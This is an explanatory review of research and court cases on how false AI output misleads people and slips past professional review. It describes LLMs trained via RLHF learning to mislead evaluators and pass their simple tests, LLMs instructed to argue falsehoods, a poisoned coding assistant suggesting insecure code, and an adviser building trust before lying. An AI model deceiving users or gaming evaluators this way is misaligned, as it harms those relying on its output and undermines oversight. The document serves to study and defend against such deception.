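A false statement may keep influencing people's reasoning even after it is explicitly corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment. Participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and then read that there was no evidence against the company. Many of their later answers still reflect the original story, such as when they agree that the company should take responsibility.

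The same could happen with an AI's summary of a patient's history. Suppose a physician reads in the summary that the patient's chest pain began after a fall, and a colleague then points out that this is wrong. The physician might remember the correction and still be too quick to diagnose a muscle injury.

Corrections are nonetheless worth making. Earlier reviews, summarised in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), found that corrections usually reduce the influence of false information without erasing it, and rarely strengthen the false belief. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, retracted information had less influence when the correction explicitly reminded readers of the original claim. A notice that an AI summary "has been updated" would therefore probably work less well than one that repeats the false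 statement and corrects it. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence that the effect applies to impressions of people.

Corrections worked well in a direct test with falsehoods from an AI, though the test covered only the general public. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked with an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the LLM to argue either for or against the theory. People who heard the case for it then had a second conversation, in which an LLM rebutted the specific false claims from the first. The changes in belief below are in points on a 100-point scale, measured from participants' starting levels.

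| | GPT-4o without safeguards | Ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction that followed | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After AI argued only against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The correction more than reversed the rise in belief. This doesn't show that it removed all the effects of the first conversation, because it also gave people reasons to doubt the theory that they may not have heard before. People who heard only the case against the theory ended up about 6 points less convinced than people who were misled and then corrected. With ordinary GPT-4o, the gap was about 10 points. Some of this gap could be continued influence from the first conversation. It could also come from differences in what the AI was trying to do, since it aimed to rebut particular claims in the correction and to argue against the whole theory in the other conversation.

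Costello and colleagues also gave their participants unusually good corrections, telling them right away that the AI had misled them and answering its false claims in detail. A professional who gets a one-line correction weeks later learns much less about what was wrong and may already have acted on the false output.

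## How planted falsehoods differ from accidental errors

In the conspiracy theory experiment, Costello and colleagues told an LLM to convince people of something false. Most of the experiments on physicians instead planted errors to imitate an AI's accidental mistakes. The false suggestions appeared on the screen like any others, and the AI did not try to talk physicians out of their doubts. These experiments only partly test deception, because someone who wants to mislead a user can choose which falsehood to tell, when to tell it and how to defend it.

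### What intention changes

Accidental errors occur on tasks the system handles poorly, which are often tasks the user handles poorly too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested an AI model that advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its advice was good overall but worse in complex cases. Physicians without AI chose the best treatment for these cases in only 47.1% of decisions (106 of 225), so many of them would struggle to recognise bad advice. But a complex case usually looks complex, which gives the physician a reason to slow down, whereas a planted falsehood can appear in a case that looks routine.

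Suppose an AI-written report makes 100 claims, ten of them false, and a reader has time to check 20. Each check of a false claim has a 90% chance of exposing it. If the errors are accidental, six of them might be among the 20 claims that look most doubtful. If someone planted them, perhaps none are. The average number of errors the reader finds is then:

| | Reader checks the 20 most doubtful claims | Reader checks 20 claims at random |
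|---|---|---|
| Accidental errors | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Planted errors | 0 | 1.8 |

Random checking is inefficient for finding accidental errors, but it works equally well wherever the errors are. It has a more than 85% chance of finding at least one of the ten planted falsehoods, and finding one is a good reason to distrust the whole report. If the report contains only one false claim, though, a random check has an 18% chance of finding it, so claims that would do serious harm if false need checking even when they look ordinary.

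A good record is also less informative when falsehoods are planted. A long run of correct answers is normally evidence of a low error rate, but a system set up to give a false answer to only one particular question would produce the same run until that question came up. The correct answers may even make the user more willing to believe the false one.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

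Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains LLMs by rewarding answers people prefer. It can make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it, because if people can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this by having people judge answers that small LLMs gave before and after such training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 hired evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per question. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run the code.

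Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. They also knew that their job was to decide whether the output was right, which is a stronger prompt to be careful than most warnings. The training made them worse at it:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
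| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance. Their approval of the models' output rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three setups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model might start by arguing for answer A and end up arguing for answer B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Some of the trained models' incorrect programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and their code was harder to read. The evaluators were still making an effort, since they spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540).

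The programming result is partly due to the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had seen in a pilot that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This is a reasonable imitation of human approval, but it trained the model directly to pass the kind of check the evaluators used. In a further comparison that supports their explanation, the researchers rewarded models for actual correctness instead. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

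The time limit must also have mattered. The passages were about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, and few people can read that much in three minutes, so evaluators often had to judge the argument without knowing the text. An expert with an hour might do much better, though one who skims would be in a similar position to the evaluators. The models were small even for 2024, so the percentages are no guide to current systems.

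### Explanations for false labels

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of deliberate falsehoods on 1,192 American adults. For each of 20 news headlines or trivia statements, participants gave a rating from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI label the statement true or false, and could then change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation that GPT-3, an early LLM, had written to justify the label. Participants learned only afterwards that some of the feedback was deceptive.

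False labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. This is fairly strong evidence that giving reasons for a false label makes it more damaging.

The claim in the paper's title is weaker. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did, but they had more room to change them. If someone first rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. A fairer test would compare honest and deceptive explanations that both contradict the participant's first answer by the same amount.

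Knowledge and reflection did not clearly protect people. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were no more resistant to false labels, with or without explanations. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation supported them. That result was only moderately significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers tested several traits, so it may be due to chance. Participants also rated their own knowledge, which is not a measure of what they actually knew.

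Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. An explanation is invalid if it could be true even if the label is wrong. For example, "the council has cut other budgets" doesn't establish that the council will close the library. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. Invalid explanations should also have reduced belief in true headlines less, but the estimate was in the opposite direction and wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't teach participants logic, so the study can't show that such lessons would help.

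One trivia example in the paper marks the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and GPT-3's explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The researchers had checked the truth of every explanation, so they seem to have missed an accidental falsehood from GPT-3, unless the mistake is only in the printed example. The mistake doesn't affect the results for headlines.

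### An adviser that argues for the wrong answer

An LLM in conversation can respond to the user's particular doubts. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), 888 people recruited online took a ten-question quiz and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted during the quiz with either Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

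Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its input might not be helpful. They weren't allowed to search the web.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Claude talked quiz-takers out of about 22% of the answers they would have gotten right alone, and human persuaders talked them out of about 11%, assuming that false arguments never led anyone from a wrong answer to a right one. With true and false arguments equally common, people with Claude were right about 69% of the time, almost the same as those working alone, so a user who looked only at average results would hardly have noticed the harm.

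The share of quiz-takers who followed Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed its true arguments showed no clear fall. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer despite Claude's argument against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Part of that drop may be an artifact of the calculation, because by definition nobody had firmly resisted Claude before the first time they did so. But the same calculation showed no drop for human persuaders, so some of it is probably real.

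Liu and colleagues found signs that Claude's advantage came partly from words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". In a follow-up with the LLM DeepSeek v3, false arguments lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. The quizzes consisted of trivia, visual or logical illusions, forecasts and similar questions for the general public, so they did not test expertise.

### When true answers prepare the way for a false one

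*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an adviser's good record makes a later falsehood more persuasive. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers warned them that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, but did not let them consult other sources.

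In the third experiment, the most useful one here, GPT-4.5 advised 420 psychology students. The researchers had instructed it to argue for assigned answers. On the first four questions, it argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. The last question was one that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and GPT-4.5 always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a discussion. The researchers also randomly chose which participants would learn the right answer after each question.

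The table shows the share of participants who gave up their right answer to the last question:

| AI's record on the first four questions | Discussion, right answers revealed | Discussion, right answers not revealed | Hint, right answers revealed | Hint, right answers not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Feedback protected people from an adviser that had always been wrong, but when the adviser had always been right, feedback raised the share of people who believed its one falsehood from 38% to 67%. With roughly 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Learning from experience can make people more vulnerable to a system that answers truthfully until an important question comes up. Trusting the fifth answer was sensible, because the adviser's first four had been confirmed right on questions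 the participants had felt sure about.

Without feedback, participants learned almost nothing about the adviser. They often resisted its false arguments on the early questions, when they were confident, but did not become warier of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they blame the adviser. An expert who can verify an answer could supply that confirmation, but many professional questions cannot be checked quickly.

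Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were more often right at first, but no harder to persuade afterwards. Physicians in the ear study likewise benefited mainly from starting with more right answers. The students' results are weak evidence about real experts, because only 3% of their ratings of their own knowledge were "advanced". However, students who scored one standard deviation above average on enjoyment of effortful thinking were about four percentage points less likely to be persuaded.

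Confidence also helped, at least when people were right. Jones and colleagues estimate that, across the four experiments, true and false arguments were about equally persuasive to people who were 50% sure of their first answer. For people who were 90% sure, true arguments had an advantage of about 17 points. This advantage did not appear with one-line hints, so the discussion itself seems to have exposed weaknesses in some false arguments. But 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Confidence should give more protection to experts who are better at judging when they are right.

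### Keeping a falsehood consistent

Someone planting a falsehood has a reason to avoid contradictions, because they give it away. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, LLMs still openly abandoned their assigned position in 8% of the conversations where it was false, compared with only one of the 1,467 where it was true.

How often the LLM conceded depended heavily on the question. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, but the researchers sometimes told the LLM to argue for day five. It conceded in 54% of those conversations, probably because simple arithmetic shows that day five is impossible. On 11 of the 30 questions, no LLM conceded.

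In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 never gave way in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions that caused the most trouble, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still given way in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a falsehood. Users may therefore find it harder to expose newer models by arguing with them.

Participants also struggled to tell deception from error. In the first experiment, those who had seen the right answers and whose adviser had been wrong every time rated the adviser 5.7 out of 7 for making mistakes and 5.9 for deliberately misleading them. The distinction matters because a user who finds an accidental error might check similar questions more carefully, while one who finds a deliberate falsehood should doubt everything from that source, including answers on subjects where it has been reliable.

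These experiments mostly tested outright lies rather than misleading selections of true statements. When arguing for a wrong answer, the LLMs made false statements in 94% of conversations. Persuaders relied on misleading but true statements alone in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. An expert who knows the facts may catch a false statement but still draw the wrong conclusion from a selection of true ones.

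### False details in a conversation

Mixing a few false details with accurate ones can change what people remember, even when they saw the correct information only minutes earlier. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article and did a short unrelated task. After that, one group did nothing more, two groups read an AI summary (one honest, one misleading), and two discussed the article with a chatbot (one honest, one misleading). The misleading summary and chatbot added false points to the accurate ones.

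Participants then had to say which of 15 points had been in the original article. Ten had been, and five were the false additions. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot falsely remembered the most additions. They also correctly remembered the fewest real points and were less confident in those memories than people in the honest groups.

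The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the difference was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people. The participants were members of the public reading about subjects such as Thai elections and shoplifting in the UK, so they had little other knowledge to connect the article to. A lawyer discussing a familiar case with a chatbot might notice a false detail that these readers missed.

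In an earlier study, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then interviewed them. Five of the questions assumed something false, such as that the robbers had arrived by car. An LLM chatbot misled people in 36.4% of their answers, compared with 26.8% for a chatbot with a fixed script and 21.6% for a written survey.

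A week later, the figure was 36.8% for the LLM and 29.2% for the survey. The LLM's lead had shrunk by about half because the survey's false suggestions had become more effective. People in the LLM group were still more confident in their false memories than the control group, according to the MIT Media Lab, where several of the researchers work.

Such memories would be a particular problem for a professional who reads a file, discusses it with an AI and later writes from memory. They may remember a detail from the AI as something they read in the file. Checking the file would reveal the error, but someone who seems to remember reading the detail there has little reason to check.

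### Professionals with a compromised assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest experiment on how a planted attack affects professionals. Thirty professional developers, 12 of them security experts, each completed three programming tasks, on encryption, a database query and a lookup of internet addresses. One group used a tool like ChatGPT that writes code on request, another used a tool that completes code as the developer types, and the third had no AI. The researchers had altered both tools to suggest insecure code.

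Depending on the task, 70–100% of the developers with the ChatGPT-like tool produced vulnerable code, and 70–90% accepted the insecure code that the researchers had planted. With the completion tool, 30–80% produced vulnerable code. If the groups were equal, each had only ten developers, so one person changes these figures by ten points. The tasks also involved mistakes that developers commonly make without AI, so the planted code can't have caused every vulnerability, though such mistakes don't as easily explain why so many developers accepted the planted code.

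Insecure code often runs well, so a developer who tests whether the program works may find nothing wrong, and a successful test may even make the code seem safe. The planted code is similar to the programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which passed the evaluators' own tests. Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, and concluded that many trusted coding tools too much because they overlooked the risk of such an attack.

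The experiment measured whether developers accepted bad code, not whether they could resist a system that argued for it. GPT-4 kept defending a wrong recommendation when consultants questioned it, but nobody had set it up to mislead them. The experiments in which an LLM deliberately argued for falsehoods used students and the public. *When AI Persuades* (2026) similarly uses an AI that justifies right and wrong answers with the same template. Few studies seem to have tested experts against a system set up to deceive them in their own field.

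It is unclear how well experts would resist planted falsehoods. Well-founded confidence should make them harder to talk out of a right answer, and they can demand details that a false argument can't supply. But an attacker could give good advice for months, then mislead the expert on a case where the expert is unsure. To measure this, researchers could have physicians diagnose cases alone and record their confidence, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would receive a false diagnosis as a plain suggestion, another would receive the same diagnosis from an LLM instructed to defend it, and the third would reconsider without advice. All three would need their usual reference works, because looking up the answer elsewhere is an expert's best defence, and most of the persuasion experiments took it away.

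## How false AI content passes through professional review

Checking an AI's answer against another source is an expert's best defence, and in most professional work several people have a chance to do it. For example, one lawyer drafts a brief, another revises it and a judge reads it. Any of them may catch a false reference, but each may also assume that someone else has checked it. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could.

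It can make three readers worse than one. Suppose a check exposes 90% of false references, and readers who do check make independent mistakes:

| Who checks | False references that get through |
|---|---|
| One reader, always | 10% |
| Three readers, always | 0.1% |
| Three readers, each on a random 30% of documents | 39% |
| Three readers, all on the same 30% of documents | 70% |

The last row could occur if all three trust the same colleague and skip the check whenever that colleague supplied the research.

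### One brief and two law firms

The sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025) documents this kind of failure unusually well because the court published the lawyers' sworn statements with it. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, and they disagreed about which internal documents the company could keep confidential. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as a special master to handle such disputes. On 7 April 2025, he asked both sides for a further brief.

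Trent Copeland, a partner at the law firm Ellis George, was busy preparing for a trial, so he sent his colleagues an outline instead of a draft. He had researched it partly with CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, which are made for lawyers, and partly with Google's Gemini. Two lawyers at K&L Gates, the other firm representing Lacey, received the outline, but Copeland didn't tell them he had used AI. He had read the State Bar's guidance on generative AI and knew he had a duty to double-check sources.

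Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, turned the outline into a brief. Vahedy verified the cases from their own research but not those in the outline, believing that Ellis George had already checked them. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, gave general comments and presumed that finalising the brief would include a citation check. Copeland's firm finalised it, and Copeland assumed that someone had done the check, but nobody had. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

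Wilner discovered the errors because the cited decisions had persuaded or "at least intrigued" him, so he looked them up to learn more. One did not contain the passage that the brief quoted, and he couldn't find a second decision at all. He emailed the lawyers about these two citations. About two hours later, they sent a new version that removed both but still contained around half a dozen other AI errors. Keech later explained that he had been confident the problem was mostly limited to what Wilner had found.

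The next day, Wilner ordered either Copeland or Keech to review every citation personally and swear to the result. Within three days, Copeland, Keech and Vahedy had gone through the whole brief and listed the remaining errors, including a second invented case.

Until then, knowing the law had not helped much, because several of the false quotations stated the law correctly. Like Hancock's references, they supported claims that an expert already believed. The usual outside check was also missing, because both sides filed their briefs at the same time and State Farm's lawyers could not examine Lacey's before filing their own.

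Wilner wrote that the brief had "affirmatively misled" him and that he had almost put the invented material in a judicial order. He threw out the brief, denied Lacey's request for further access to documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

The sworn statements come from people facing sanctions, who had good reason to describe misplaced trust instead of indifference, although Wilner saw no reason to doubt them. The lawyers were also rushing to meet a deadline. The case therefore can't show how much of the failure came from the lawyers relying on each other and how much from haste.

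### Errors in judges' own orders

That summer, two federal judges made the mistake Wilner had narrowly avoided. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to the court on 22 July about misstated case outcomes and invented quotations in the opinion, and Neals withdrew it the next day. Neals later said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without authorisation and against chambers policy.

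On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. An appeals court later found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record, and attributed phrases to the law that it does not contain (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate attributed the errors to a draft that a law clerk had prepared with the AI tool Perplexity, and said the draft had reached the docket without his chambers' usual review.

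The state's lawyers raised the errors two days after the order. Wingate replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited an appeals decision that does not exist. The news outlet Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month. In October 2026, the appeals court vacated the injunction Wingate had since issued and sent the case to a different judge.

The corrections in Mississippi and in Lacey's case fixed errors that someone had pointed out but left others in place. A single invented citation is strong evidence that nobody properly checked that part of the document, and perhaps that nobody checked any of it, so the sensible response is to check the whole document again.

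In both judges' cases, the losing side reported the errors. Litigants are well placed to spot such errors because they know who the parties are and what they have said. But the winning side has much less reason to look for mistakes in an order it likes, so errors that no party has an interest in exposing may well go uncorrected for longer.

### What the database of court cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the main public list of court cases involving material hallucinated by AI. He had identified 2,334 worldwide by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). To be included, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing. The court must also have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, although Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not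 confirmed (*AI Hallucination Cases*). He doesn't count mere accusations or try to cover every fake citation.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) found that 885 (59%) of the 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026 involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The few others involved parties such as experts, judges and prosecutors. The lawyers' entries rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

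Only the cases involving lawyers and other professionals show much about how trained readers fail, and some of those professionals were careless by any standard. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, two New York lawyers filed court decisions in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Vahedy is a better example of a careful reader, having verified the cases from their own research and trusted a respected colleague for the rest.

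Of the 117 US lawyer entries that name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. This count doesn't show which tools are safer, because most entries in the data don't name a tool and nobody knows how many lawyers used each one without trouble. A study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering.

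Charlotin's quarterly total fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models. The decline may be real, but he also finds some decisions late, so the third-quarter total may still rise. His list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, when it held only 117 from the fourth quarter, which suggests that some of the additions were from earlier quarters.

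### A government report and conference papers

False references have also passed through review outside the courts. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The Associated Press reported that October that the report, which cost about A$440,000, contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to nonexistent academic work.

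Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, caught the errors by reading the published report. He first noticed a book attributed to a colleague, which he had never heard of and which was outside her field. Unlike in Lacey's case, a false reference conflicted with what an expert knew, but that knowledge was specific to the person cited. A reviewer who knew welfare policy just as well but had never met Rudge's colleague might have missed the error.

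Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the department had paid for evidence as well as conclusions. Neither Deloitte, in its own review, nor the department, in accepting the report, had caught the false references, though anyone could have looked them up.

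Peer review has failed in the same way, even among people who know a great deal about LLMs. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding at least 100 invented citations in about 50 (roughly 1%) of 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Several reviewers normally read each paper, and its authors should have read it too, but the errors came to light only when GPTZero checked the accepted papers.

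GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. The conference's organisers responded, fairly, that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. Reviewers have limited time and may reasonably spend it on the method and results. But false references can pass review when authors and reviewers each rely on the other to check them.

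### What such cases can and can't measure

These cases prove that trained readers miss errors that a short search would expose. They don't show how often this happens. The number of court cases on record depends on several quantities at once:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing a false citation × share of those that a court notices and discusses × share of those decisions that Charlotin finds

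The number of recorded cases doesn't show how many court filings contain false AI content, because nobody knows what share of them courts notice. A thousand recorded cases could come from 1,100 false filings if courts notice about 90% of them, or from 100,000 if courts notice 1%.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates a rate anyway. Clio, which sells software to law firms, divided the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or so American cases then in the database, and got one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher because some errors go unnoticed. The 40 million also include every case in which nobody used AI, so the rate is a very poor measure of the risk in an AI-assisted brief.

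The decline in 2026 may also partly reflect undetected errors. In February, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder to spot than invented cases. If they are replacing invented cases, the number of errors that courts notice could fall faster than the number that lawyers file.

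The NeurIPS figure comes closer to a rate, because GPTZero scanned thousands of papers regardless of whether anyone had complained. But it measures the share of accepted papers with invented references. To calculate how often reviewers miss an invented reference, we would also need to know how many they caught. A scan of references also can't detect omissions, such as an important study that an AI literature search failed to find.

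Experiments with planted errors can measure how often people miss them. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, for example, nurses and physicians accepted half of the false recommendations. But nearly all participants in such experiments worked alone. Nobody told them that a colleague had already checked the output or would check it later, so the experiments can't show how much protection a second reader adds.

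A fairly simple experiment could test whether diffusion of responsibility makes lawyers miss false citations. Researchers would give lawyers a brief with planted false citations and randomly tell some that an associate had checked it, others that a colleague would check it later, and the rest that they were the only reviewer. If it does, the first two groups would look up fewer citations and miss more of the false ones than the third.

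### Citation checks, named responsibility and disclosure

Automatic citation checks are the most obvious remedy, since software can compare every reference with a database in seconds, even when reviewers assume that someone else has done it. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking AI's legal work against court records, and Charlotin has developed his own reference checker. Legal databases have also begun to display warnings about invented authorities, according to UNC Law Library. These warnings should help later readers, because a fake case can look real once a genuine court document mentions it.

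Citation-checking software catches only the kinds of error it tests for. In Lacey's brief, software that only tested whether each case existed would have caught the two invented ones and missed most of the roughly nine errors. At least three other citations were to real decisions but quoted words that were not in them. Comparing the quotations with the decisions would have caught those too. Finding a genuine quotation that doesn't support the argument still takes a reader who knows the law. People may also treat a clean result from the software as proof that someone has reviewed the brief.

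Naming the person responsible should reduce diffusion of responsibility, but putting a name on a document isn't enough. US federal rules already treat a lawyer who submits a document as certifying that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, and Copeland's name was on Lacey's brief. After Wilner ordered that a particular lawyer check every citation and swear to the result, the same people who had missed the errors found them in three days. By then they also knew that the brief contained errors and that Wilner might punish them, so the assignment alone doesn't explain the improvement.

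Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of each cited case attached to the final version, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. If the copies have to come from a court's website or a legal database, the printing requirement should stop invented cases even when the second reviewer is careless. Otherwise, it might not, since the lawyers in *Mata* submitted made-up copies. The requirement is less effective against false quotations, because someone still has to read the printout to catch them.

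Neals adopted several levels of review and a written ban on AI for clerks and interns who draft opinions. The review is probably more useful, because the intern had already broken chambers policy. K&L Gates also had restrictions, blocking its lawyers from using legal AI tools such as CoCounsel until they had completed training, but the false citations came in an outline from another firm.

Disclosure would have addressed that weakness. If Copeland had mentioned AI, Vahedy would have had a specific reason to check the outline, and Wilner considered the lack of disclosure a serious part of the failure. Some judges now require disclosure. José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, wants filers to identify AI-generated passages, name the tools and certify that they have checked all citations, according to *Judges AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist*. Other courts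 apply the same rules whether or not filers used AI. A 2026 court rule described by UNC Law Library requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, and one federal appeals court considered a certification rule for AI but declined to adopt it.

A general duty to verify also covers human mistakes and doesn't depend on anyone remembering which sentences came from an AI. Disclosing AI use is likely to do more good when one colleague passes work to another, before several people have built on it, than when the work reaches the court. As AI becomes a routine part of drafting, readers will also learn less about where to look from a notice that appears on every document.

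Courts have also tried to encourage disclosure after an error. In two 2026 decisions that Vaquill AI summarises, federal appeals courts indicated that the lawyers would or might have received lighter penalties if they had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to explain where an error came from, which helps the reader judge what else may be wrong. Lacey's lawyers withheld that information when they quietly replaced two citations.

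No good evidence shows how any of these procedures affects errors. Sanctions did not stop the growth in cases at first. Langham (2026) reports 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July. But lawyers and the public were also using AI more, and the numbers might have grown faster without penalties. The later decline isn't good evidence that court rules worked either, because AI models improved over the same period.

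Researchers could get a better answer by running the same citation checker over random samples of filings from courts that adopted a rule and courts that did not, before and after the change. The results would include errors that no judge had noticed. They would also give courts an estimate, which they currently lack, of how many false citations are in the filings they have already accepted.

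## Warnings, confidence signals, training and incentives as safeguards

Courts have mostly adopted their procedures without testing them, but researchers have run randomised experiments on several safeguards for individual users. The results are easy to misread because almost anything that makes people distrust an AI will make them reject more of its false answers. A good safeguard does so without making them reject more of its true answers, so it should widen the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

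Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and users follow 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If a warning cuts these shares to 60% and 30%, users follow 20 fewer wrong answers but also 180 fewer right ones, and the gap between the two shares stays at 30 points. If the warning instead cuts the shares to 78% and 30%, users still follow 20 fewer wrong answers but only 18 fewer right ones. Users may reach some of the rejected right answers on their own, so the actual loss can be smaller.

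### A traffic light for AI-trained physicians

The most relevant trial tested a safeguard on physicians who had already taken a course on LLMs. Qazi and colleagues posted the results in June 2026 as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They had earlier found that false suggestions misled similarly trained physicians in Pakistan. In the new trial, 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

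One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three LLMs rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating determined the light's colour. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

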